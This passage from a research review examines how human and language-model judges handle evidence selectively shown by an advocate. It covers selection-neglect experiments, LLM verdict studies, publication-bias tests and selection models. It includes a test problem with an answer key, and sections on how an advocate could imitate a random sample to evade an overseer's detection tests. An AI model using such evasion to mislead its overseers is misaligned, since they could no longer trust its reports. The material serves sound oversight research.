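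These experiments don't show whether people forget about the missing items or think of them but get the calculation wrong. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) separated these two explanations by giving two groups the same information in different forms. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They saw one number and said whether they expected the average to be above or below 100. An information source then showed them every other number on the side they had picked, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach three. All participants had to pass a quiz on these rules.

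The hidden numbers were therefore easy to work out. For someone who had guessed high, each hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, and so 70 on average. The control group saw a 70 on the screen for each hidden number. In one task the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two more were hidden. Averaging the visible numbers gives 130, while counting the hidden ones as 70 each gives the correct estimate of 110. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 in the group that had to remember the hidden numbers.

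Enke expresses this error as a fraction:

$$\text{neglect}=\frac{\text{answer}-\text{correct answer}}{\text{naive answer}-\text{correct answer}}$$

It is 0 for someone who allows for selection fully and 1 for someone who ignores the missing items. The average was 0.49, but few participants were close to it. Enke estimated a typical value for each person across eight tasks and found that 60% were at or very near 0 or 1. Among those who answered consistently, the figure was 87%. Jin and colleagues also found that most receivers were close to fully naive or not naive at all, and Farina and colleagues could explain their receivers' errors with a mixture of the two types.

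Because of this split, a panel of human judges whose average answer shows half the error that ignoring selection would cause may contain some people who allow for selection almost perfectly and others who don't allow for it at all. Averaging their answers would keep that half of the error, whereas testing each person beforehand would show whose answers to use.

### Feedback, stakes and reminders

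Higher stakes did not improve receivers' guesses. Jin and colleagues had some participants play a final round at ten times the usual payoff, and receivers' guesses were still about 14% of the scale away from the best guess, much as before.

Feedback reduced errors in one experiment but not in another. When Jin and colleagues told players the secret number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.9, and receivers hardly overestimated in the last 15 of 45 rounds. In Enke's experiment, people who had already completed six tasks with feedback neglected the hidden numbers as much as people who had not. Farina and colleagues' receivers saw the true colour and all the sender's balls after each round, but still made the errors shown in the table during the last 15 of 30 rounds.

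The difference probably depends on how clearly the feedback exposes the mistake. In the secret-number game, silence always looks the same, so a receiver who responds to it by guessing 3 soon notices that the answer is usually 1 or 2. In the other two experiments, the evidence changed every time and chance affected the result, so a wrong answer could look like bad luck. Most real judges face these same conditions, and many never learn the true answer. A designer could train them by showing the complete pool of evidence after each practice case and pointing out what the advocate omitted, though none of these experiments tested that.

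A reminder worked better than feedback in Enke's experiment. One group saw a hint to pay attention to the numbers the information source had not shown. The average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. The hint contained no new information or help with the calculation, so many people must have been able to do it but had not thought of the missing numbers. When Enke asked separately for the average of numbers that were all above or all below 100, almost 80% of participants answered correctly.

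Two further results support this explanation. In one treatment the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. The hidden numbers should still have pulled the estimate towards 100, but many people averaged only the visible ones. In another comparison, Enke made the visible numbers easier to average, or showed fewer of them, without changing how hard the hidden ones were to infer. This lowered neglect by 0.2 to 0.3. People who were busy with the visible evidence apparently had less attention left for what was missing. An advocate could exploit this by showing evidence that takes effort to process, even if every item is accurate and relevant.

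### Language models and visible conflict

Language models can fail at an earlier step, by giving a one-sided verdict when they have been shown evidence for both sides. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this with claims and evidence from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96.

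The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 18.7% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of them. Xu obtained these figures with instructions that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label, explained when to use it and gave three examples. When Xu only listed the four labels, the newer models gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the same claims. The rates depend on the dataset's labels, and Xu did not complete a planned human check of those labels.

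Xu then asked the models, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Where their one-sided verdicts had been correct, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. The other two models failed the checks Xu had set in advance for this test, because they often missed conflicts they had identified in their original verdicts.

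A model may identify a conflict when asked directly without having taken it into account in its verdict. Another of Xu's experiments tested the verdict more directly by having models list the evidence on each side and then decide with that list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a one-sided verdict on a conflicting claim in 27 cases, and it had listed opposing evidence in 18 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had listed opposing evidence in 23 of its 33 such cases. Asking a model to list both sides therefore does not ensure that its verdict reflects them.

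Voting hid some conflicts that individual models reported. In nearly half of the panel's one-sided verdicts, two models outvoted a third that had not taken a side. Returning "conflicting" whenever any panel member did would have reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it would also have lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

All of this measures how judges handle conflict they can see. Xu gave the models both sides of the evidence, so they did not have to infer that anything was missing. A judge could pass Xu's test perfectly and still make the full inference error when an advocate shows only one side.

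Xu's results for claims labelled as having insufficient evidence are a little closer to the problem of omission. The four newer models gave a one-sided verdict on 9% to 29% of these 35 claims. This suggests that the models sometimes decide on too little evidence, but the evidence was insufficient because the annotators had failed to find enough, not because anyone was hiding it.

### Warning a model that its record is incomplete

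Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what models conclude when a record lacks an entry. They used internet technical standards, which newer standards sometimes replace. Each model had to check an answer that cited a standard, and received the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document. In some conditions, the model also received a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues had deleted half the record's entries at random, and where an entry was missing, the replaced standard was wrongly listed as still in force.

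The next table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught when the record lacked the relevant entry. It also shows in how many of 48 cases the model wrongly rejected a standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

| Model | Caught: documents only | Caught: with record | Caught: record and warning | False alarms: documents only | False alarms: with record | False alarms: record and warning |
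|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the record made every model worse at catching these errors, although the documents had not changed. In most of the missed cases, the models made no comment. Changing the line to the true statement that the record listed no replacement helped little. Gemini then caught six, GPT-5.5 ten, Claude 11 and Gemma none. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma. The recovery was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but not for Claude, which had lost fewer catches.

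The record always listed a standard still in force as "in force", and it listed a replaced one that way half the time, so an "in force" line should have halved the odds that the standard had been replaced. This weak evidence should seldom have overturned what Gemini and GPT-5.5 could tell from the documents in 23 of 24 cases. Without a warning, the models gave the record far too much weight. Gemini and GPT-5.5 behaved much as if they had no record when they were warned.

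Shah and colleagues take the return of the false alarms as a sign that the models went back to relying on the documents alone, rather than using both sources better. They argue that a model weighing both sources would have had no reason to reject more of the updated standards, since the record was right about those. But a model can't tell which lines are right. Once it learns that the record has gaps, it should trust all the "in force" lines less, so even a perfect judge would raise some more false alarms. Better evidence for their reading is that Gemini and GPT-5.5 each raised exactly as many false alarms as they had without the record, when a partly reliable record should have prevented a few. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each model raised only six or eight false alarms.

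The warning did not include the amount missing, so the models could not calculate the right weight. A designer who knows that a record omits about half of all replacements should give the judge that figure. Designers should also test any warning on cases where nothing is missing, because a warning that makes the judge suspicious of everything could look successful if every test case has a gap.

This experiment still doesn't test whether a model allows for an advocate's selection of evidence. Shah and colleagues removed entries at random, and the models could find the truth in the documents without inferring anything from the missing entries.

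### Tests of inference from omission

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can spot text that has been removed from a document. Each model received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The best of 14 models scored 71.2% on a measure that penalises both overlooked deletions and false reports. On changes to computer code, no model scored above 40.0%. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

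The benefit of markers is reminiscent of Enke's control group, who saw the hidden numbers on the screen. But a model in *AbsenceBench* can compare the copy with the complete original, whereas a judge facing an advocate has no original and must infer what the missing items probably contain from the fact that somebody left them out.

Games of persuasion between models come closer to testing whether a judge allows for selection. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a model playing a prosecutor chooses how to present a case to a model playing a judge. In one example, the prosecutor conceals information and focuses on ambiguous evidence. But the prosecutor can also play down evidence in words, so we can't tell from the judge's response what it inferred from omission alone.

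Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built a similar game from the records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. Models judged guilt in three rounds, seeing more of the evidence each time. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other. The models had seen all the evidence by the end, so the experiment tests how they update their beliefs and whether order matters. A researcher could turn it into a test of selection by stopping after the first round and varying whether the model is told that the prosecution chose the evidence.

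A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that separately tests whether a language model draws the right conclusion from what an advocate left out. Such an experiment would have to show the judge the same items each time, change only what the judge knows about how they were selected, and compare the answers with a correct probability.

### A short test with the running example

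The running example meets these requirements. A tester can give a person or a model the following problem:

> A claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each of 20 pieces of evidence independently favours the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Someone who wants you to accept the claim looked at all 20 pieces and showed you as many favourable ones as they could, up to five. You see five pieces, all favouring the claim. What is the probability that the claim is true?

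The other versions change only how the five favourable items reached the judge, apart from the last, which puts the whole pool on view.

| What the judge learns | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Someone drew the five items at random from 20 | 0.884 |
| The advocate could show at most five, from a pool of 20 | 0.513 |
| The advocate could show at most five; pool size not given | Between 0.5 and 0.884 |
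| The advocate showed every favourable item, from a pool of 20 | 0.017 |
| The advocate showed every favourable item; pool size not given | No more than 0.884 |
| All 20 items are visible: five favourable and 15 unfavourable | 0.017 |

The last version works like Enke's control group. It contains the same information as the version in which the advocate shows every favourable item from a pool of 20, but the judge can see the unfavourable items instead of having to infer them. A judge who answers correctly only when all 20 items are visible is neglecting the missing ones, while a judge who gets both versions wrong may just be bad at the arithmetic. Enke's formula turns the size of the error into a score. When the advocate can show five items from 20, an answer of 0.70 gives (0.70 − 0.513)/(0.884 − 0.513), or 0.50, so the judge has made half of the necessary correction. If the judge's answer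 for the random draw isn't 0.884, the tester should replace 0.884 in the formula with that answer, so that the score doesn't count a general arithmetic error as neglect.

If the judge isn't told the pool size, no single answer is correct, but the judge's answers should still be consistent with each other. The tester can ask afterwards how many items the judge thinks the advocate had to choose from. A judge who says "about 20" but gave a probability of 0.85 has recognised the selection without using it, like the models that could identify a conflict but gave a one-sided verdict. A judge who asks for the pool size before answering has noticed that the answer depends on it, and the tester should record this separately.

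A person should see only one version, because comparing two would reveal the purpose of the test. For a model, the tester should start a new conversation for each version and run each version at least 20 times with varied wording. A strong model may recognise the problem as a textbook exercise and calculate the answer, which wouldn't show that it allows for selection in ordinary work. The tester should therefore repeat the test inside a realistic task, such as assessing a contractor who has had 20 reviews and submits five good ones, with the same probabilities given in the background material.

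A tester can check whether a reminder helps by adding a sentence that asks the judge to consider what it has not been shown. The tester should add the same sentence to the version with the random draw, where the correct answer is still 0.884. If the reminder lowers the judge's answer there too, it has made the judge more suspicious in general and not better at allowing for selection.

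## Detecting selection in what the judge is shown

A judge that is poor at discounting selected evidence needs some other warning that the evidence was selected. Selection is easiest to detect when the whole pool is available for comparison. Suppose a presenter, who may or may not be selecting, shows five favourable items in the running example, and the pool holds eight favourable items and 12 unfavourable ones. Five items drawn at random from that pool would all be favourable only 0.4% of the time. If 12 of the 20 were favourable, the figure would be 5.1%, and the same five items would be much weaker grounds for suspicion.

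### Comparing a text with a known pool

Counting items is not enough when the presenter writes a summary, because a summary can contain every fact and still favour one side. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured this with 160 invented decisions, such as whether a family should join a health insurance plan. Each came with three favourable facts and three adverse ones. A language model summarised the six facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once in a role such as an enrolment specialist whose programme aimed to enrol more families. The facts and their order stayed the same, so systematic differences between the summaries came from the change of instruction.

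Giannouris and colleagues scored every summary on five measures and subtracted the neutral score from the score with a goal. The last column averages the results for 12 model configurations.

| Measure | How it is calculated | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Text about favourable facts minus text about adverse ones, divided by the total | 0.056 |
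| Order | Share of favourable–adverse pairs with the favourable fact first (ties count half) | 0.106 |
| Loss of numbers | Share of the numbers in the facts that the summary leaves out | 0.016 |
| Framing | Average wording score: 1 if it helps the goal, 0 if neutral, −1 if it hurts the goal | 0.202 |

The models rarely dropped facts, including 99.6% of adverse facts under the neutral instruction and 98.5% when given a goal. The average change in selection amounts to one extra adverse fact lost in about 54 summaries. But the framing score rose for every model, and the average rise was equivalent to changing one statement in five from neutral to helpful wording. All 12 models also moved favourable facts forward, 11 of them significantly. In the insurance example, a yearly maximum of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most out-of-network care became an "emergency safety net".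 That summary included all six facts, so it would have passed a check for omission.

Another language model assigned the framing scores, and it agreed with a manual check in 79 of 100 cases. Two human annotators also gave the measures some support when they compared pairs of summaries without knowing which summary was written with a goal. They judged the summary written with a goal more misleading 56% of the time for the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and 14% of the time for the 25 pairs with the lowest.

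The low rate of omission may not carry over to larger pools. Six short facts fit easily into a summary, so the models could serve the goal without leaving any out, but an advocate who can show only five of 20 items has to drop 15. An overseer who has the full pool should therefore check for omission as well as order and wording. To get a baseline, the overseer can have the same model summarise the same pool without the goal, as Giannouris and colleagues did.

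### One case and a series of cases

The judge usually sees only the items shown, not the pool they came from. In the running example, all five items are favourable in 4.4% of random draws and 97.4% of the sets the advocate selects. Seeing five favourable items therefore multiplies the odds of selection by about 22.

How strongly a full set of favourable items indicates selection depends on how common selection is. If one presenter in 20 selects, a full set raises the probability of selection only to 54%. False alarms also fall mostly on presenters whose claims are true, who produce 88% of the random draws with five favourable items.

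A series of cases from the same presenter is far more informative, because each full set multiplies the odds again. After three in a row, the probability of selection is 99.8%. An overseer can also set an alarm for a certain number of full sets:

| Cases | Full sets that trigger the alarm | False alarms | Catches an advocate who always selects | Catches one who selects in a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
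| 1 | 1 | 4.4% | 97.4% | 23% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.8% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 50 | 7 | 0.6% | over 99.9% | 96% |

These figures assume that the cases have separate pools and that half the claims are true. The second assumption matters little, because an honest presenter who took on only true claims would still show three full sets in a row less than 0.05% of the time. Misjudging the strength of the items matters more. If each item favoured a true claim with probability 0.9, that same presenter would show three full sets in a row 21% of the time, and the overseer would then accuse someone who merely had excellent evidence.

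### Tests from published research

Readers of published research also see a series of results from a hidden pool. They have no random sample to compare these results with, so statisticians have worked out from theory what honestly reported results should look like, and they test for departures from that pattern.

A *funnel plot* sets each study's estimated effect against its standard error. Precise studies lie close to the average and imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides, so the plot looks like a funnel. If journals publish only significant results, an imprecise study is published only when its estimate is large, and part of the funnel's wide end is missing. Suppose the true effect is zero and journals publish only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Published estimates then average 2.34 standard errors, which is 0.23 for a study with a standard error of 0.1 and 1.17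 for one with a standard error of 0.5. A regression of the estimated effect on the standard error detects this increase.

A slope can also appear without selection. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, examined 291 estimates of how far pupils fell behind during the pandemic. The slope was significant, but the studies had expressed their results in standard deviations of test scores. Dividing an estimate and its standard error by the same standard deviation can make the two correlated without any selection. Real differences between countries also made the plot harder to interpret. A correction based on the funnel made the estimated loss larger, when removing a preference for large losses should have made it smaller. The test is also useless if all the studies are about equally precise, because there is then no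 range of precision over which to fit a slope.

*Caliper tests* count the results just above and just below a significance threshold. In a narrow band the two counts should be similar, so a surplus of barely significant results suggests that researchers kept trying until they passed the threshold. But the counts can also differ because many studies have similar power and their results cluster near the threshold. Rounding creates another cluster at a test statistic of exactly 2. Luskova and colleagues found no robust surplus in the learning data, but researchers may still have selected results in ways unrelated to the threshold.

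The *p-curve* is the distribution of p-values across studies. When there is no true effect, every p-value is equally likely, and when there is one, small p-values are more common. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019), in *Detecting p-hacking*, proved that for many common tests, the curve without p-hacking never rises and has no jumps, whatever the mixture of true effects. A rise towards 0.05 is therefore a sign of p-hacking. In practice, the test doesn't work when studies are very large. In the learning data, the median sample was 50,000, and so many p-values were close to zero that the curve was uninformative.

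A researcher who runs several independent tests and reports the smallest p-value also escapes this check, because the curve becomes steeper and never rises. Elliott and colleagues therefore added a limit on its height. In a one-sided test, a study whose true effect is *h* standard errors contributes exp(*hz* − *h*²/2) to the height of the curve at *p*, where *z* is the critical value for *p*. This is largest when *h* equals *z*, so no mixture of true effects can lift the honest curve above

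$$\exp\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\right)$$

At *p* = 0.1 the limit on the curve's height is 2.27. If there are no true effects and every researcher reports the smallest of five p-values, the height there is 5 × 0.9⁴, or 3.28. This curve falls everywhere, but at *p* = 0.1 it is too high to come from honest reporting.

### How often the tests succeed

In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) simulated literatures with no true effects in which half the researchers p-hacked. Each simulation began with 5,000 p-values, and the tests used those up to 0.15. Some p-hackers stopped at their first p-value below 0.05, while others tried every analysis and reported the smallest p-value. The p-hackers varied the control variables in a regression, the instruments (outside variables used to isolate a causal effect) or the time lags used to calculate the standard error.

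| What researchers varied | What they reported | Counts just below 0.05 | Jump at 0.05 | Shape and height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables | First result below 0.05 | 7.8% | 26.3% | 70.2% |
| Control variables | Smallest p-value | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Instruments | First result below 0.05 | 7.0% | 19.1% | 95.2% |
| Instruments | Smallest p-value | 4.7% | 4.4% | 14.2% |
| Time lags | First result below 0.05 | 22.0% | 15.2% | 22.1% |
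| Time lags | Smallest p-value | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |

The last three columns give the share of simulations in which each test raised an alarm. The tests aim at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a figure near 5% means the test detected nothing. The widely used count of p-values just below 0.05 did poorly in almost every setting. The combined test of shape and height did much better, but mainly against researchers who stopped at the threshold. When journals were also ten times as likely to publish significant results, this test raised an alarm in at least 99.5% of simulations in every setting. An alarm may therefore be caused by the journals' selection of results rather than by p-hacking.

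This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the tests on an advocate, because the advocate in the running example behaves much like a researcher who reports the smallest p-value. It shows the most favourable items available and has no threshold to reach.

Some of this weakness is unavoidable because selected and honest results can have the same distribution. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) starts from the usual model, in which an honest test statistic is a true effect plus a normal error. Suppose the true effects in a field follow a standard normal distribution, and every researcher takes two independent measurements and reports the higher. Each published result is then a normally distributed true effect plus the higher of two normal errors. An honest field would produce exactly the same distribution of results if its true effects were distributed like the higher of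 two normal errors and its own errors were distributed like the first field's true effects. No test on the published results can then tell the two fields apart.

Variation in true effects hides the selection. If every study had the same true effect, the highest of eight measurements would have a variance of 0.37, while honest results cannot have a variance below 1. Selection that depends on a threshold, by contrast, leaves a jump in the distribution, which honest reporting never does, so a large enough sample will reveal it.

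Faridani's test measures how far the published results are from the nearest distribution that honest reporting could produce. Given enough data, it detects every form of selection that is detectable from the distribution of results. In 19,155 results from economics articles, it found evidence of selection for all four research designs examined, whichever way Faridani handled rounding. Seven older tests found none once Faridani had added random noise to undo the rounding, a common precaution. None of the tests found robust evidence of selection in 17,680 outcomes from large medical trials. But if true effects vary over a range and the share of selective researchers is only of the order of 1/√*n* among *n* results, no valid test detects selection more often than it would raise a false alarm if there were none.

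### What the judge's evidence must supply

The tests transfer to a judge only if the evidence has the right form.

| Test | What the items must supply | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel asymmetry | An effect and a standard error for each item, with real differences in precision | Other links between effect and precision |
| Counts around a threshold | A score for each item and a known threshold the advocate aims at | Showing the best items regardless of any threshold; rounding; natural clusters |
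| Rising p-curve | A valid p-value for each item | Reporting the smallest p-value; very large samples |
| Jumps in the p-curve | Many valid p-values and a known threshold | Selection that ignores the threshold |
| Height of the p-curve, or distance from the nearest honest distribution | Hundreds or thousands of p-values or test statistics | Varied true effects; mild selection |

An AI agent's reports on its own experiments could meet these conditions, since each run has a score, a standard error and often a target to beat. Witness statements and quotations from a document don't meet them. A judge could rate how strongly each quotation supports the claim, but no theorem gives the distribution those ratings would have if the quotations were chosen honestly.

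The designer of a judge trained on random evidence can use that evidence to check for selection, which is better than relying on a theorem. The judge can rate the items in random sets from settled cases and in an advocate's sets, and the designer can compare the two distributions of ratings. A classifier like the one Cai and colleagues train to tell two kinds of data apart would also detect unusual combinations of items. Both methods need the two groups of cases to be similar, because the evidence in an unusually strong case will differ from the random sets even without selection.

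### Advocates who imitate a random sample

An advocate with plenty of evidence can avoid all these tests by showing a set that looks like a random sample from the state of the world it wants the judge to believe in. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* studies this strategy for very large collections of data, where chance variation in the proportions is negligible. One of its examples is an algorithm that forecasts rain. The first two columns of figures below show how often a good and a poor algorithm produce each kind of result. The other two show what the owner of a poor algorithm can do with 900 forecasts.

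| Result | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm | Owner's 900 forecasts | The 600 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry, was dry | 60% | 40% | 360 | 360 |
| Forecast rain, was rain | 20% | 20% | 180 | 120 |
| Forecast rain, was dry | 10% | 30% | 270 | 60 |
| Forecast dry, was rain | 10% | 10% | 90 | 60 |

The 600 forecasts have exactly the proportions of a good algorithm. They include failures, so they don't look selected. The owner of a good algorithm who had made only 600 forecasts would show the same set. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, every set shown matches the complete data of some possible sender, so the receiver can never tell from the data alone that anything is missing.

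The number of forecasts shown can still help the receiver. To imitate a good algorithm, the owner of a poor one has to leave out a third of the forecasts, because correct dry forecasts are 1.5 times as common for a good algorithm and the owner runs out of them first. If the receiver knows that nobody could have made more than 900 forecasts, a set of 700 with these proportions must come from a good algorithm, since the owner of a poor one would have needed 1,050. Knowing the exact number made would expose the omission, which is one reason for the research logs and audits discussed later.

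Recording more detail can also make imitation harder. Suppose correct dry forecasts in winter make up 15% of a good algorithm's results and 5% of a poor one's. If the records include the season, the owner of the poor algorithm has only 45 such forecasts among 900 results, and can show at most 300 results that match a good algorithm's proportions. This limit depends only on the kind of result with the largest ratio of the good algorithm's share to the poor one's, so in very large collections, extra detail that doesn't raise this ratio doesn't help the receiver.

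Published research has a version of the same problem. Faridani imagines an editor who publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given that result, that the true effect is positive. The published results then have the same distribution as those from a field where every result is published and every true effect is positive. If the true effects follow a standard normal distribution, a third of the published results come from negative true effects.

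In the running example, the advocate can vary the number of favourable items it shows to match random draws of five from a true claim's pool, showing five in 7.8% of cases, four in 25.9%, three in 34.6%, and so on. Even a false claim's pool nearly always has the items needed. The alarm for full sets is then useless, and the naive judge accepts 68% of claims whether they are true or false. But the naive judge's average probability for the claim falls to 0.59, compared with 0.88 for a full set of favourable items, so even a test that the advocate can evade limits how much the advocate can raise the judge's probability.

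The series as a whole looks like one from an honest presenter who takes on only true claims. The judge can tell the imitator from an honest presenter once it learns which claims were false. On those claims, randomly drawn items are favourable only 40% of the time, while the imitator's are favourable 60% of the time. With 40 items from eight false claims, an alarm set at 22 or more favourable items would catch the imitator 79% of the time and falsely flag an honest presenter 4% of the time.

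## Correcting the judgment with a selection model

A judge that knows the evidence was selected still needs a way to correct its estimate. A *selection model* does this by assigning each possible result a probability of being reported and adjusting the estimate accordingly. Statisticians built these models for meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, so their inputs are usually measured effects with standard errors.

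### The corrected likelihood

Suppose a study of a true effect θ produces a result *x* with density *f*(*x* | θ), and such a result then reaches the judge with probability *p*(*x*). The product of the two describes results that both occur and get through. The judge sees only those results, so we divide the product by its total over all possible results:

$$f_{\text{shown}}(x\mid\theta)=\frac{p(x)\,f(x\mid\theta)}{\int p(t)\,f(t\mid\theta)\,dt}$$

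*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) uses this form throughout. When the judge compares two values of θ for the same result, the *p*(*x*) in the numerator cancels, so the whole correction comes from the denominator, which is the probability that a study with true effect θ reaches the judge. Doubling every reporting probability doesn't change the comparison, so the judge only needs to know their relative sizes.

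Take a true effect of 0.2, measured with a standard error of 0.2, and suppose only results with a *z* value above 1.96 are shown. A result must then exceed 0.392, which happens 16.9% of the time. The average shown result is

$$0.2+0.2\times\frac{\varphi(0.96)}{1-\Phi(0.96)}=0.2+0.2\times1.493=0.499$$

where φ is the standard normal density. If other results appear a tenth as often as significant ones, they make up a third of what the judge sees, and the average falls to 0.38.

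A judge that knows the selection rule can use it to estimate θ from the shown results. If the errors are normal with a known standard error, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the value at which the expected average of the shown results equals their observed average.

| True effect | Average shown: significant results only | Average shown: others a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.468 | 0.086 |
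| 0.1 | 0.481 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.499 | 0.380 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 | 0.465 |
| 0.4 | 0.555 | 0.527 |

If many results average 0.499 under the strict rule, or 0.380 under the looser one, the corrected estimate is therefore 0.2. If the strict rule applies but a judge uses the column for the looser one, it will estimate about 0.35 from an average of 0.499, instead of 0.2.

In the strict column, raising the true effect from zero to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the average, so the judge needs many results to tell the two effects apart. With 20 results, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, compared with 0.045 for 20 random results. Under the looser rule, the standard error is 0.044, so a few unfavourable results restore nearly all the precision the judge had lost.

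A single result shown under the strict rule is weak evidence about the effect. A result of 0.50 should multiply the odds of an effect of 0.2 rather than zero by 1.10, but a naive judge multiplies them by 7.4. The correct factor rises to about 5.5 for 20 results averaging 0.499, and to about 4,900 for 100 results with the same average. Andrews and Kasy also give a 95% confidence interval for a single result, which contains every θ for which the result would fall in the middle 95% of shown results. For a result of 0.50, this interval runs from −0.89 to 0.87 under the strict rule and from −0.05 to 0.87 under the looser rule. The usual uncorrected interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89.

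Sometimes the judge also knows how many results are missing, perhaps from a trial registry. Each missing result then multiplies the likelihood by the probability that a study stays hidden, which under the strict rule is 83.1% for an effect of 0.2 and 97.5% for an effect of zero. If the registry lists 39 other studies that never appeared, the odds based on those studies and the single result of 0.50 are 67 to 1 in favour of an effect of zero over 0.2.

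A Bayesian needs the correction only in some cases. Andrews and Kasy show that if every study measures a different effect, drawn from a known distribution, a Bayesian should interpret a shown result the same way with or without selection, because only one study measured that effect and the judge has seen its result. But if all the studies measure the same effect, the shown result may be the best of many attempts, so the number of attempts matters. A pool of evidence on one claim consists of attempts at the same question, so a judge facing an advocate needs the correction.

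### Weight functions and the Copas model

In practice the judge must estimate the reporting probabilities. Hedges (1992), in *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*, lets them change in steps at chosen p-values. The analyst

1. picks the steps, for example at 0.05, and gives the most significant band a weight of 1;
2. assumes that true effects vary between studies around a mean μ with variance τ², so that a study with standard error σ has results with variance τ² + σ²;
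3. calculates each study's chance of landing in each band, multiplies it by the band's weight and adds up the products to get the denominator;
4. searches for the μ, τ and weights that make the reported results most probable.

A jump in the frequency of results is one clue to the weights. In the worked example with the looser rule, results just above 0.392 are ten times as common as results just below it. Honest reporting would produce no jump, so the size of this one indicates the weight. Measuring the jump requires results on both sides of it. If only significant results appear, the model's estimates depend entirely on the shape of the upper tail.

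McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016), in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, recommend at least three parameters: the average effect, the variation between studies and one weight for insignificant results. Simpler models, including p-curve and p-uniform, assume that only significant results appear and that every study has the same true effect. McShane and colleagues consider both assumptions nearly always false in behavioural research. A selection rule with more steps can be more realistic but needs more studies. Analysts commonly require that a weaker result never has a better chance of appearing than a stronger one. *Selection models with monotone weight functions in meta analysis* (2011) points out that every selection model substitutes assumptions for missing data.

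The Copas model separates the effect of a study's size from the effect of its result. In the version set out by Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, each study has a hidden score

$$Z=\gamma_0+\frac{\gamma_1}{s}+\delta$$

and appears if *Z* is above zero. Here *s* is the standard error, δ is standard normal noise, and a positive γ₁ gives precise studies a better chance. The noise has correlation ρ with the study's own sampling error. If ρ is zero, small studies may go missing but their results play no part, and the average isn't biased. Otherwise, the average published result is

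$$\mu+\rho\,s\,\frac{\varphi(u)}{\Phi(u)},\qquad u=\gamma_0+\frac{\gamma_1}{s}$$

With *s* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, studies that appear after having a 20% chance of doing so overstate the effect by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.06 for those that had an 80% chance.

The data rarely determine all these parameters at once. A study's absence could come from a low γ₀ or from an unwelcome result, and the published studies may fit either explanation. Analysts therefore often try several fixed values for some of the parameters and see how the estimate changes.

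### Learning the rule from replications

Andrews and Kasy found a way to estimate the reporting probabilities without assuming their shape. It uses projects that repeat a set of published studies with new samples. Without selection, the original and the replication are two draws from the same distribution, so a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. If insignificant originals appear a tenth as often, the first combination will be ten times as common. In general, for any two results *a* and *b*,

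$$\frac{\text{frequency of original } b,\ \text{replication } a}{\text{frequency of original } a,\ \text{replication } b}=\frac{p(b)}{p(a)}$$

The replications must be reported regardless of their results. If their sample sizes differ from those of the originals, the errors must also be normally distributed so that the analyst can adjust for the difference.

When there are no replications, Andrews and Kasy compare precise studies with imprecise ones. If a study's precision is unrelated to the true effect, the imprecise results should look like the precise ones with extra noise added, and gaps among the imprecise results show which ones are missing.

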